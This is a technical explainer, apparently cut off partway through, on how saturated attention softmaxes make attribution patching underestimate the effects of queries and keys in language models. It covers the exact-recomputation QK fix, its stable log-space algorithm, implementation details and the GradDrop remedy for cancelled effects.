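# Correcting attribution patching for saturated attention: exact softmax recomputation, dropped gradient paths and integrated gradients compared

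## What attribution patching estimates and why saturated attention defeats it

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to one of the network's outputs. Researchers apply it mainly to large language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a model does by the computations inside it. Neel Nanda introduced the technique for language models, though engineers had earlier used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network they could remove. Testing every part directly takes one run of the model per part, whereas attribution patching saves compute by estimating the results of all those tests from a single gradient.

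Attribution patching's estimate can be badly wrong, and one cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between words. When attention is almost entirely on one word, its gradient nearly disappears, so the parts of the model that control it look unimportant even when they are decisive. The main remedies are to recompute the attention step exactly, to repeat the gradient calculation with one layer left out each time, or to average many gradients along a path. The problem is easiest to see inside a single attention head.

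### Inside an attention head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer adds something to those vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, in which each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), whose neurons work on one position at a time.

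A head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, it takes the dot product of that position's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ that it may read, which in a language model means the current position and the earlier ones. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length $d$ gives the attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

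$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The attention weights $\alpha_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Queries and keys therefore determine how much of each position's value enters the output.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so if there are only two positions and one scores 6 higher, it gets about 400 times the other's weight. The head is then close to saturation, meaning its weights are so near 0 or 1 that small changes in the scores barely move them.

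### The experiment that attribution patching imitates

Activation patching, the direct test, needs two prompts and a number to measure, called the metric. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of prompts about countries. The clean prompt, on which the behaviour of interest occurs, gives the city as Barcelona and leaves the model to fill in the country. The noise prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing. The metric could be the log-probability of "Spain".

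The experimenter first runs the model on the noise prompt and stores its activations, the values that its components compute along the way. A run on the clean prompt gives the ordinary value of the metric. Then comes another run on the clean prompt, in which the experimenter overwrites one component with its stored noise value and lets everything downstream recompute. The change in the metric is that component's patch effect. Write $a$ for the component's clean activation, $a'$ for its noise activation, and $m(\cdot)$ for the metric on the clean prompt as a function of this one activation. The patch effect is

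$$I = m(a') - m(a).$$

A component here can be as small as one neuron at one token position, or one head's query, key, value or output vector at one position. Since the two prompts differ only in the city, a large effect suggests that the component handles the city or information derived from it. Components that handle English grammar, or the fact that the answer should be a country, behave much the same on both prompts, so patching them has little effect.

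Patching can also run the other way, from the clean prompt into the noise prompt, and the two directions can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with AND and OR gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one doesn't break the behaviour, but restoring either one brings it back. Corrupting a clean run therefore tests whether a component is necessary, and restoring a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. From here on, "patch effect" means the effect of corrupting a clean run, which is the direction Kramár and colleagues use.

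Activation patching provides good evidence because it requires no approximation and no training. For that reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use copying a whole state as their reference for methods that learn which part of a state to copy. The drawback is that each component needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron components in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Patching all of them for one pair of prompts would take a month at a thousand forward passes per second.

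### One gradient in place of billions of runs

Attribution patching starts from the observation that $m$ is a differentiable function. Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that a patch makes, and imagine applying it gradually, so that the metric becomes $g(t) = m(a + t\delta)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The patch effect is $g(1) - g(0)$. Taylor's theorem expands it around the clean run:

$$g(1) - g(0) = g'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(0) + \dots$$

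By the chain rule, $g'(0)$ is the dot product of $\delta$ with the gradient of the metric. Keeping that term and dropping the rest gives the attribution patching estimate:

$$\hat{I} = (a' - a)^{\top}\, \nabla m(a).$$

Attribution patching saves computation because one backward pass, from the metric to the input, gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation. The gradient in the formula depends only on the clean run, so the same backward pass serves every component. Each prompt pair therefore needs one backward pass and two forward passes, one per prompt to get the activations, whether the model has a thousand components or 2.7 billion. For a set of prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative effects on different pairs do not cancel.

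The estimate's accuracy depends on the terms that the formula drops. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$ plus a remainder, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Under a smoothness condition, the remainder grows at most with the cube of the patch's size. The estimate is therefore good when the patch is small or the metric responds to it nearly linearly. But the patch's size depends on the difference between the two prompts, so it is not guaranteed to be small.

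Attribution patching does worst where the metric is flat. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn against using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and clean outputs as the metric. The divergence is never negative and is zero on the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero and attribution patching returns zero for every component. A suitable metric avoids this problem, but the softmax creates similar flat spots inside the model that changing the metric can't remove.

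### Why the softmax gradient vanishes

Differentiating the softmax, as in *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025), gives

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1 - \alpha_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_k} = -\alpha_j \alpha_k \quad (k \neq j).$$

The first expression peaks at 0.25, when the weight is one half. It falls to about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999. It shrinks in the same way as the weight approaches zero, so a weight near zero is as insensitive to its own score as a weight near one.

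The metric's gradient has to pass through this factor to reach the scores. If $b_k$ is the derivative of the metric with respect to the weight on position $k$, the chain rule gives the form found in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025):

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_k} = \alpha_k \Big( b_k - \sum_j \alpha_j b_j \Big).$$

When $\alpha_k$ is near 0, the factor in front makes the gradient nearly 0. When $\alpha_k$ is near 1, the weighted average inside the bracket almost equals $b_k$, which also makes the gradient nearly 0. *Echo* (2026) proves the limiting case for queries, where the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query is exactly zero if one weight is exactly 1 and the others are 0.

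The key and query gradients are these score gradients multiplied by the query and the keys, respectively, so they vanish too. The part of any earlier component's gradient that passes through the keys and queries also vanishes. Value vectors don't have this problem, because the head's output is linear in the values when the attention weights are held fixed.

Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions with "extremely small gradients", so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d}$. This scaling helps with training, but it does not stop a trained head from concentrating its attention, and many do. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B have strong attention sinks. A sink is a position, often the first token, that captures most of a head's attention whatever the text. This is a weaker condition than saturation,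 so we can't infer from the 80% figure how many heads are saturated.

### A head with two positions

Suppose a query can attend to two positions, with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the metric is the attention weight on position 1. The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid of the score difference, $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The example extends to more positions because, as Kramár and colleagues note, the softmax becomes a sigmoid whenever only one key varies. The pooled score of all the other positions, $\log \sum_{j \neq 1} e^{s_j}$, then replaces $s_2$.

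On the clean prompt, position 1's score is 6 higher than the other position's. Patching in the noise key makes it 2 lower. The attention weight on position 1 falls from $\sigma(6) = 0.9975$ to $\sigma(-2) = 0.1192$, so the patch effect is −0.878. The head now attends mostly to the other position.

Attribution patching uses only the slope at the clean score, $0.9975 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.00247$. Multiplying this by the change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.0197, about 45 times too small. Adding the second-order term brings the estimate only to −0.098, still nine times too small, because the curvature at 6 is also tiny. The derivatives there contain almost no information about the steep drop at lower scores.

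Other pairs of scores give quite different errors:

| Relative score, clean to noise | Weight, clean to noise | Patch effect | Attribution patching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | 0.9975 to 0.1192 | −0.878 | −0.0197 |
| −6 to 2 | 0.0025 to 0.8808 | +0.878 | +0.0197 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.1192 to 0.9975 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 6 to 9 | 0.9975 to 0.9999 | +0.0023 | +0.0074 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.5000 to 0.9997 | +0.500 | +2.000 |

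The second row reverses the example: the head ignores the position on the clean prompt but would attend to it if its key changed. The third row swaps the two prompts of the original example, and the estimate comes within 5% of the true effect because the slope at −2 is close to the average slope between −2 and 6. Swapping the prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, since another head may saturate on the noise prompt instead, and the swapped experiment measures a different effect. In the fourth row, both scores lie on the flat part of the curve, so the true effect and the estimate are both negligible. Saturation is a problem only when the clean score is on the flat part and the noise score is off it. In the last row, the clean score is where the curve is steepest, and the estimate is four times too large, predicting a change of 2 in a weight that cannot exceed 1.

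### What happens in real models

Kramár and colleagues looked for these misses in Pythia-12B, an open research model, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. They ranked the attention components by true patch effect and again by estimate. Many components, especially keys and queries, ranked high by true effect but far lower by estimate. In many of those cases the patch changed some attention weight by a large amount, as the two-position example predicts.

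They also describe an unrelated failure, cancellation, in which a component raises the metric through one path and lowers it through another. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient of one path can make the estimate orders of magnitude smaller than the true effect.

Correlations between estimates and true effects are a poor way to detect either problem. In the best-known early example, Syed and colleagues (2023) found a weak fit ($R^2 = 0.27$) in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They were scoring edges, the connections between components, and the outliers they examined were overestimates of the kind in the table's last row, where the metric bends away from its initial slope. The weak fit is evidence against trusting the magnitudes of the estimates, but it provides little evidence about saturated keys. Ranking edges by these rough scores still recovered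 known circuits better than a slower search method on two of three tasks.

Later measurements of attribution patching's accuracy vary widely. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.35 and 0.72 for attention heads, depending on the model and task. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the correlation is 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and an insignificant 0.089 for π0.5. Accuracy also depends on the size of the component. *RelP* (2025) shows that attribution patching in GPT-2 Small is less accurate for whole MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running sum that the layers add to. Estimates that are good on average can still include a few very bad ones. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total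 error in a GPT-2 example.

A large underestimate does more harm than a large overestimate, because most careful users go on to check the estimates. They usually sort the components by absolute estimate and run activation patching on them from the top down, a procedure Kramár and colleagues call verification. This exact test catches an overestimate early, and the mistake wastes only one forward pass. An underestimated component may never be tested. The key in the two-position example has a true effect of 0.878, but it would be tested after every accurately estimated component with an effect above 0.02.

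Zhang and Wang give a real case from GPT-2, on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. One head, the twelfth in the fifth layer, ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate is 4.4 times too low. They attribute the error to the later network's response in general, without singling out a saturated softmax, but the consequence for verification is the same, since checking only the top 20 heads by estimate would miss this one. Checking every head is easy in GPT-2 Small, which has only 144, but checking all of 2.7 billion components would be the full sweep that attribution patching was supposed to avoid.

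## Recomputing the attention softmax for query and key patches

Attribution patching is inaccurate on saturated attention because of one step, the softmax, which takes little compute to calculate exactly. Kramár and colleagues therefore introduced the QK fix, named after the queries (Q) and keys (K) it applies to. It computes exactly how a patch changes the attention weights and uses the gradient only for the steps after that.

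### From patched scores to an estimate

The fix starts from the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store every head's queries $q'_i$ and keys $k'_j$.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the queries, keys, scores and attention weights.
3. Run the backward pass from the metric and store the gradient at the attention weights. Write $b_{ij}$ for the derivative of the metric with respect to $\alpha_{ij}$, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$.
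4. For each query or key, compute the weights that would result from patching it alone, subtract the clean weights, and multiply the differences by the gradient.

Backpropagation reaches the attention weights before this head's softmax, so saturation in the head shrinks the gradient at the queries and keys but not the gradient at the weights.

A patched query changes the weights at its own position only. The new weights combine the noise query with the clean keys:

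$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q'_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s'_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s'_{il}}}, \qquad \hat{I}^{\,Q}_i = \sum_{j \le i} (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\, b_{ij}.$$

Each query requires one new set of scores and one new softmax. Doing this for every query takes about as much compute as attention in an ordinary forward pass.

Keys are harder because every later position reads them. Patching the key at position $t$ changes one score at position $t$ itself and one at each position after it, and each changed score alters a whole set of weights. If $\alpha^{(t)}_{ij}$ are the weights after that patch, the estimate for the key is

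$$\hat{I}^{\,K}_t = \sum_{i \ge t}\, \sum_{j \le i} \big(\alpha^{(t)}_{ij} - \alpha_{ij}\big)\, b_{ij}.$$

The ordinary gradient for a key contains the same sum over later positions. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives this sum for a related attribution method. Recomputing the softmax changes only the terms inside the sum.

Evaluating the key formula literally is slow. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T$ keys, up to $T$ positions attend to each key, and each of those positions has up to $T$ weights to recompute, so the work grows as $T^3$. A prompt of 1,024 tokens requires about 358 million weights per head, compared with about 525,000 in the clean run.

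### A shortcut for keys

Most of that work is unnecessary, because patching one key changes only one score at each position that reads it. Take one such position and drop its index $i$. Its score on position $t$ changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{q \cdot (k'_t - k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and its other scores stay the same. For the other positions only the softmax's shared denominator changes, so their weights all grow or shrink by the same factor. Two weights that stood at 4 to 1 before the patch still stand at 4 to 1 after it.

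The patched position's own weight follows from its odds, $\alpha_t / (1 - \alpha_t)$. The odds equal $e^{s_t}$ divided by the sum of the other exponentials, and the patch leaves that sum alone. Adding $\Delta$ to the score therefore adds $\Delta$ to the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{\alpha'_t}{1 - \alpha'_t} = \log \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t} + \Delta.$$

The sigmoid function turns the new log-odds back into a weight. The other positions divide the remainder in their old proportions, which gives the change in the whole set of weights:

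$$\alpha' - \alpha = \lambda\,(e_t - \alpha), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha'_t - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector with a 1 at position $t$ and 0 everywhere else. At position $t$ the right-hand side is $\lambda(1 - \alpha_t)$, which is the change in $\alpha_t$ by the definition of $\lambda$. At any other position $j$ it is $-\lambda \alpha_j$, so every other weight changes in proportion to its original value.

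Multiplying by the gradient gives this position's contribution to the key's estimate:

$$r_t = \lambda\,(b_t - \bar{b}), \qquad \bar{b} = \sum_j \alpha_j b_j.$$

The average $\bar{b}$ is the same for every key, so we compute it only once per reading position. Each key then takes a fixed number of operations, so the total number of operations for a head grows as $T^2$, as it does for the attention computation.

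Where the fix uses $\lambda$, ordinary attribution patching multiplies the same bracket by $\alpha_t \Delta$, which comes from the softmax derivative. The two factors agree when $\Delta$ is small and always have the same sign, so at a single reading position the fix rescales a key's contribution without reversing it. The key's total across reading positions can still change sign, because the rescaling differs between them.

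The shortcut doesn't work for queries because a new query changes all of its position's scores, so the weights don't keep their proportions. But each query needs only one new softmax, which takes little compute even without the shortcut.

### An example with three positions

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three positions, and a noise key lowers the first score by 5. The first position's odds are $0.90/0.10 = 9$. Multiplying them by $e^{-5}$ gives 0.0606, so the new weight is $0.0606/1.0606 = 0.057$ and $\lambda$ is −8.43. The one-hot vector minus the clean weights is (0.10, −0.08, −0.02). Multiplying it by $\lambda$ gives the weight changes, (−0.843, +0.674, +0.169).

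| Position | Clean weight | Weight after the patch | Weight the gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.754 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.189 | 0.11 |

The gradient predicts a change in the right direction but only about half as large, because it uses −4.5 in place of −8.43. If the metric's gradient with respect to the three weights is (2, −1, 0), then $\bar{b}$ is 1.72 and the bracketed term is 0.28. The estimated contribution is then −2.36 with the fix and −1.26 with attribution patching.

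The difference is modest because a weight of 0.90 is not very saturated. In the earlier two-position example, the clean weight was 0.9975 and the score fell by 8, so $\lambda$ is −355, whereas attribution patching uses −7.98. The metric was the weight on position 1, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the bracket is 0.00247. The fix therefore gives the true patch effect, −0.878, compared with −0.0197 from attribution patching.

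The agreement is exact because nothing follows the softmax in that example. For the same reason, the fix would give the true effect for every pair of scores in the earlier table. This includes the rise in relative score from 0 to 8, where the fix gives 0.500 and attribution patching overestimated the effect as 2.000.

### Keeping the arithmetic stable

The formula for $\lambda$ divides by $1 - \alpha_t$, which a computer may round to zero when the position is saturated. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight becomes exactly 1 once its score is about 17 above the rest. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, a lead of a little over 6 is enough. Algorithm 4, in the appendix by Kramár and colleagues, avoids the division by working with logarithms. For one reading position it takes the clean scores, the scores against the noise keys, and the gradient on the weights:

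1. Compute the log of each weight, $\ell_j = s_j - s_{\max} - \log \sum_i e^{s_i - s_{\max}}$. Subtracting the largest score first keeps every exponential at or below 1.
2. Compute the log-odds $d_j = \ell_j - \log(1 - e^{\ell_j})$. At the highest-scoring position $1 - e^{\ell_j}$ may round to zero, so there compute the log-odds directly from the scores, as that position's score minus the log of the summed exponentials of the others. The largest of the other scores comes out of the sum first, as in step 1.
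3. Add each score's change to its log-odds and take the log of the sigmoid. The result is the patched log weight $\ell'_t$.
4. Let $c_t = \ell'_t - \ell_t$ and compute

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} e^{\,d_t + c_t + \log(1 - e^{-c_t})} & \text{if } c_t > 0, \\ -e^{\,d_t + \log(1 - e^{c_t})} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

5. Multiply $\lambda$ by $b_t - \bar{b}$. Summing the results over reading positions gives each key's estimate.

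Both cases in step 4 equal $e^{d_t}(e^{c_t} - 1)$. The split matters when a patch almost eliminates a weight, because $c_t$ is then a large negative number and $e^{-c_t}$ in the first case would overflow.

These steps keep $\lambda$ finite, but step 5 can still go wrong under extreme saturation. When the top weight rounds to 1, $\bar{b}$ rounds to $b_t$ and the bracket becomes zero. The estimate is then zero too, which is the very error that the fix should remove. An algebraically equal form avoids the problem:

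$$r_t = (\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)\,(b_t - \bar{b}_{-t}),$$

where $\bar{b}_{-t}$ is the average gradient over the other positions, weighted by a softmax over their scores alone. In the three-position example this average is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 0 = -0.8$, and $-0.843 \times 2.8$ gives −2.36 as before. Only one position can hold more than half the weight, so an implementation can use this form for the highest-scoring position and Algorithm 4's form for the rest.

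### Cost and limits

Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes. The query and key corrections each require about one attention computation, while a forward pass also computes the MLPs. Positions before the first token that differs between the prompts can be skipped, because their activations are identical in the two runs and patching them has no effect.

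The QK fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys, so an experimenter who looks only at head outputs or neurons would see no change. Suppose an early head writes the city's name into the residual stream, and a saturated head in a later layer reads it through a key. The fix gives a good estimate for the key but not for the early head, because the early head's gradient still runs backwards through the later head's softmax.

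The fix still approximates everything after the attention weights linearly, including the MLPs, the later attention layers and the final computation of the metric. A second flat region downstream can therefore cause the same failure. If the metric in the two-position example becomes $\sigma(12\alpha_1 - 6)$, another sigmoid that is nearly flat at the clean value, the true patch effect is −0.987, but the fix gives −0.027. This estimate is 45 times the one from plain attribution patching, but still 37 times too small.

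Patching a key requires one more approximation. It changes the attention weights at many later positions at once, and the formula adds up the effects as if each change happened alone. If two of those positions feed the same downstream neuron, their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Zhang and Wang argue that this downstream error is usually the larger one, and call local corrections such as the QK fix structurally incomplete. Their evidence comes from neurons in three model families, where the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's second derivative produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

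That result rules out a local correction based on the second derivative, which describes the curve only near the clean value. The QK fix instead evaluates the function at both the clean and patched values. Neurons offer a test of how much this difference matters.

### The same problem in neurons

GeLU, the activation function in Pythia's neurons, is nearly flat for inputs well below zero. If a neuron's input is −3 on the clean prompt and 2 on the noise prompt, its output rises by 1.96. The slope at −3 predicts a change of −0.06, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

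For individual neurons, the solution is to take the gradient after the activation function. Replacing a neuron's input with its noise value has the same true effect on the model as replacing its output, but the estimates differ because only the input estimate treats the activation function as linear. Kramár and colleagues use the neuron's output for this reason.

Measurements by Zhang and Wang show a large gain. In Pythia-2.8B, attribution patching had a median error of 35.4% when they used the neurons' inputs and 6.2% when they used the outputs. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 35.2% and 4.3%. These results fit poorly with their claim that the local nonlinearity matters less than the downstream network. At least for neurons, computing the activation function exactly removes most of the error, even though curvature at a single point predicts that error badly.

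The QK fix takes the gradient at the attention weights and computes how each query or key patch changes those weights. This serves the same purpose as taking the gradient later, which can't be done in quite the same way for queries and keys because one key affects a different set of weights at every later position.

### Edges between components

Researchers often score the edges between components to learn how the components work together. To measure an edge's effect exactly, they patch the earlier component but let the change reach only the later one, keeping everything between them at its clean value. The later component then affects the rest of the model as usual.

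Attribution patching estimates an edge's effect as the dot product of the change that the earlier component makes to the residual stream and the metric's gradient at the later component's input. Each vector depends on only one of the two components, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for every edge that involves that component.

The QK fix breaks this separation for edges that end in a query or key. The change in attention weights depends on which earlier component causes it and on the head's existing scores. The program must therefore convert each earlier component's change into a change in scores and recompute the weights before applying the gradient. This applies the exact softmax to the direct connection from the early head to the saturated key, which the single-component version misses. Effects through indirect routes between the two are still approximate.

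Kramár and colleagues give the extra cost as a multiplier on the work of scoring these edges. With $T$ tokens, keys of length $d$ and a residual stream of $D$ dimensions, it is

$$\min\left(\frac{T+1}{2},\; d\left(1 + \frac{T+1}{2D}\right)\right).$$

The two terms correspond to two orders of multiplication. On short prompts, it takes less compute to pass the clean queries or keys back through the head's weight matrices first and compare the results with each change in the residual stream, while on long prompts it takes less to convert each change into a query or key first. In Pythia-2.8B, where $d$ is 80 and $D$ is 2,560, the multiplier is 10.5 for a 20-token prompt and 96 for a 1,024-token prompt. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, so the fix takes much more compute for edges than for single components.

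The MLP fix is a matching correction for edges that end in a neuron. The program estimates how the earlier component changes the neuron's input, applies the activation function exactly to get the new output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient there. If each neuron is its own component, this adds no multiplications. If a whole MLP layer counts as one component, the program has to recompute every neuron in the layer for each incoming edge. This adds substantially to the computation on short prompts, but hardly matters on long ones, where the attention edges require much more.

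Edge estimates must also account for layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a component. Nanda suggested holding the scaling factor at its clean value. Kramár and colleagues analysed this in a toy model consisting only of the normalisation step. Freezing the factor gave no error when the clean and noise vectors had the same length, and it generally helped when they were more than 60 degrees apart. It mostly made the estimate worse when the two vectors were close together, so it suits patches to the whole residual stream better than patches to one head or neuron.

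There are also edges inside a head, from each query, key and value to the head's outputs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores them by computing the head's output with one query, key or value patched, then approximating how that output affects the metric. If the approximation uses the gradient at the output, this gives the same estimate as the QK fix, because the output is a weighted sum of values and therefore linear in the attention weights. But the edge version gives a key a separate score for each position that attends to it, and these scores add up to the QK fix's estimate for the key.

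### Running the fix on a real model

Many models run attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which compute a head's output in small blocks and never store the full set of attention weights, so a program can't read the weights or their gradients from the kernel. The simplest solution is an ordinary implementation that stores the weights, but this takes more memory. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, so a 1,024-token prompt has about a billion attention weights, which fill more than 4 GB in 32-bit format. The gradients take the same amount of memory again.

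The linearity of the head's output offers another way. If $z_i$ is a head's output at position $i$ and $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, then

$$b_{ij} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}.$$

A program can save the queries, keys, values and output gradients, all of which exist outside the fused kernel. It can then rebuild the attention weights and their gradients one head at a time and discard them after use.

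The causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones, can cause invalid values. Implementations often apply it by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, and subtracting minus infinity from itself is undefined. The program should therefore compute the change in scores before it applies the mask, and set the contributions of forbidden positions to zero. Padding tokens need the same treatment. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and its log-odds are infinite. Its contribution should also be set to zero.

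In grouped-query attention, which is common in recent models, several heads share one key. Patching the shared key changes the scores in all of those heads, so the estimate of its effect must sum over the heads as well as over later positions. Sometimes an experimenter wants a key's effect through only one head. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, measured this kind of effect with exact patching in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They recomputed one head's scores with the replacement keys while the three other heads in its group kept the original keys.

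Gandikota and colleagues' results also show why it is useful to score queries and keys separately. Their model had to find a named shape in a row of panels and give the letter inside it. When they replaced the queries of eight heads with those from another run, the model gave the letter inside the other run's shape in 81.0% of cases. When they replaced the image keys that eight heads read, the model searched for the original shape according to the other image's layout in 83.1% of cases. Patching a shared key has a different true effect from patching that key only as one head reads it, so verification has to patch whichever of the two the estimate describes.

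Other mistakes come from saving the queries and keys too early. Many models rotate them by an angle that depends on their position (rotary encoding), and some normalise them first. Dot products of vectors saved before these steps don't give the model's actual scores. Gandikota and colleagues patched queries after both steps, which is also the safest choice here. The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart.

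Kramár and colleagues note that their corrections also apply when the experimenter replaces activations with zeros or an average instead of values from a noise prompt. But a key of zeros produces a score of zero, not an attention weight of zero, so it may receive more attention than before if the head's other scores are negative.

Anyone using the QK fix will probably have to write or at least check some of the code. Zhang and Wang report that there is no official implementation of AtP*, the method that combines the QK fix with a second correction for cancellation. The GitHub repository koayon/atp_star has an independent PyTorch version. Its task list includes the QK fix, Algorithm 4 and removing the code's dependence on GPT-2, so a user should confirm which of these are done before applying it to another model. Another starting point is TransformerLens, a library that gives access to a model's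 queries, keys, scores and weights. In its source file *abstract_attention.py*, grouped-query attention is a separate class from ordinary attention, so code written for one needs checking on the other.

Two checks on a short prompt will catch most errors. The fast key method should match the slow $T^3$ calculation, and the patched weights should match those from an activation patching run. For a very small patch, the corrected estimate should also be nearly the same as the one from ordinary attribution patching.

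Published results for "AtP*" need a similar check, because a reimplementation may compute something else. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version from the paper and describe its attention correction as linearising the softmax's backward pass, whereas the QK fix recomputes the softmax exactly. They also score heads by their outputs, and the QK fix leaves those estimates unchanged. Their comparison therefore doesn't measure how well the fix works on queries and keys, for which Kramár and colleagues designed it.

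## Dropping layers from the backward pass to expose cancelled effects

The QK fix corrects the softmax step for queries and keys but does not address cancellation, the other failure that Kramár and colleagues found. Cancellation can also affect neurons and head outputs.

A component affects the output both directly and indirectly. Its direct effect is the change in the output when its own contribution to the residual stream changes and every later layer's contribution stays at its clean value. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, whose contributions change because their input has changed. The two effects nearly cancel when they have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes.

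Suppose that patching a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly, and that a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.90. The patch effect is 0.10. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, its estimate of the patch effect is 0.01. The 10% error in the indirect effect makes this estimate ten times too small, because the indirect effect is nine times the size of the patch effect.

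If the direct and indirect effects were wrong by the same proportion, the total would be wrong by only that proportion. But the indirect effect usually has the larger error. The direct route contains little besides the final normalisation and the output layer, which Zhang and Wang treat as close to linear, while indirect routes also pass through the softmaxes and activation functions of later layers.

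### Which paths a dropped layer removes

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient set to zero each time. To see what this removes, write $r_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for what the layer adds, so that $r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(r_{\ell-1})$. If $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_\ell$, the effect of a small change after layer $j$ on the end of the residual stream is

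$$\frac{\partial r_L}{\partial r_j} = (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{j+1}).$$

For a component in layer 1 of a three-layer model, the product expands to $I + J_2 + J_3 + J_3 J_2$. The four terms correspond to the four paths to the output: straight along the residual stream, through layer 2 only, through layer 3 only, and through both.

The same expansion works at any depth. The attribution patching estimate is a sum over every subset $s$ of the layers after the component's own:

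$$\hat{I} = \sum_{s} \hat{I}^{\,s}.$$

The empty subset gives the direct effect. In a model with 36 layers, a component in layer 1 has $2^{35}$ paths, about 34 billion, and one backward pass adds up their effects. Effects can therefore cancel between any of these paths, including two indirect ones.

Dropping layer $\ell$ replaces $J_\ell$ with zero, which removes every path through that layer and leaves the others unchanged:

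$$\hat{I}_{-\ell} = \sum_{s \,\not\ni\, \ell} \hat{I}^{\,s}.$$

In the three-layer model, dropping layer 3 leaves $I + J_2$. If layer 3 caused the cancellation, the estimate from this pass is much larger.

### The procedure

GradDrop uses the same two forward passes as attribution patching:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and the clean prompt, and store the activations.
2. For each layer $\ell$ from 1 to $L$, run a backward pass from the metric with the gradient at that layer's contribution to the residual stream set to zero.
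3. In each pass, multiply every component's change in activation by its gradient to get $\hat{I}_{-\ell}$.
4. For each component, add the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divide by $L - 1$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big| \hat{I}_{-\ell} \big|.$$

5. If there are several prompt pairs, average the results over them.

Setting the gradient to zero is equivalent to holding the layer's contribution at its clean value while the component changes. The clean run already computed that value, so the method needs no new forward passes. The program must zero only the gradient of what the layer adds to the residual stream, because zeroing the gradient of the whole stream at that point would also block the direct path and every other path that skips the layer.

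Kramár and colleagues multiply the average over the $L$ passes by $L/(L-1)$, because a component's direct effect appears in only $L - 1$ of them. The remaining pass drops the component's own layer, which sets its estimate to zero because the component's output reaches the rest of the model only through that layer's contribution. The factor restores the direct effect to full size. For a component in the last layer, the result should equal the absolute value of the ordinary estimate, which is a convenient way to check the code.

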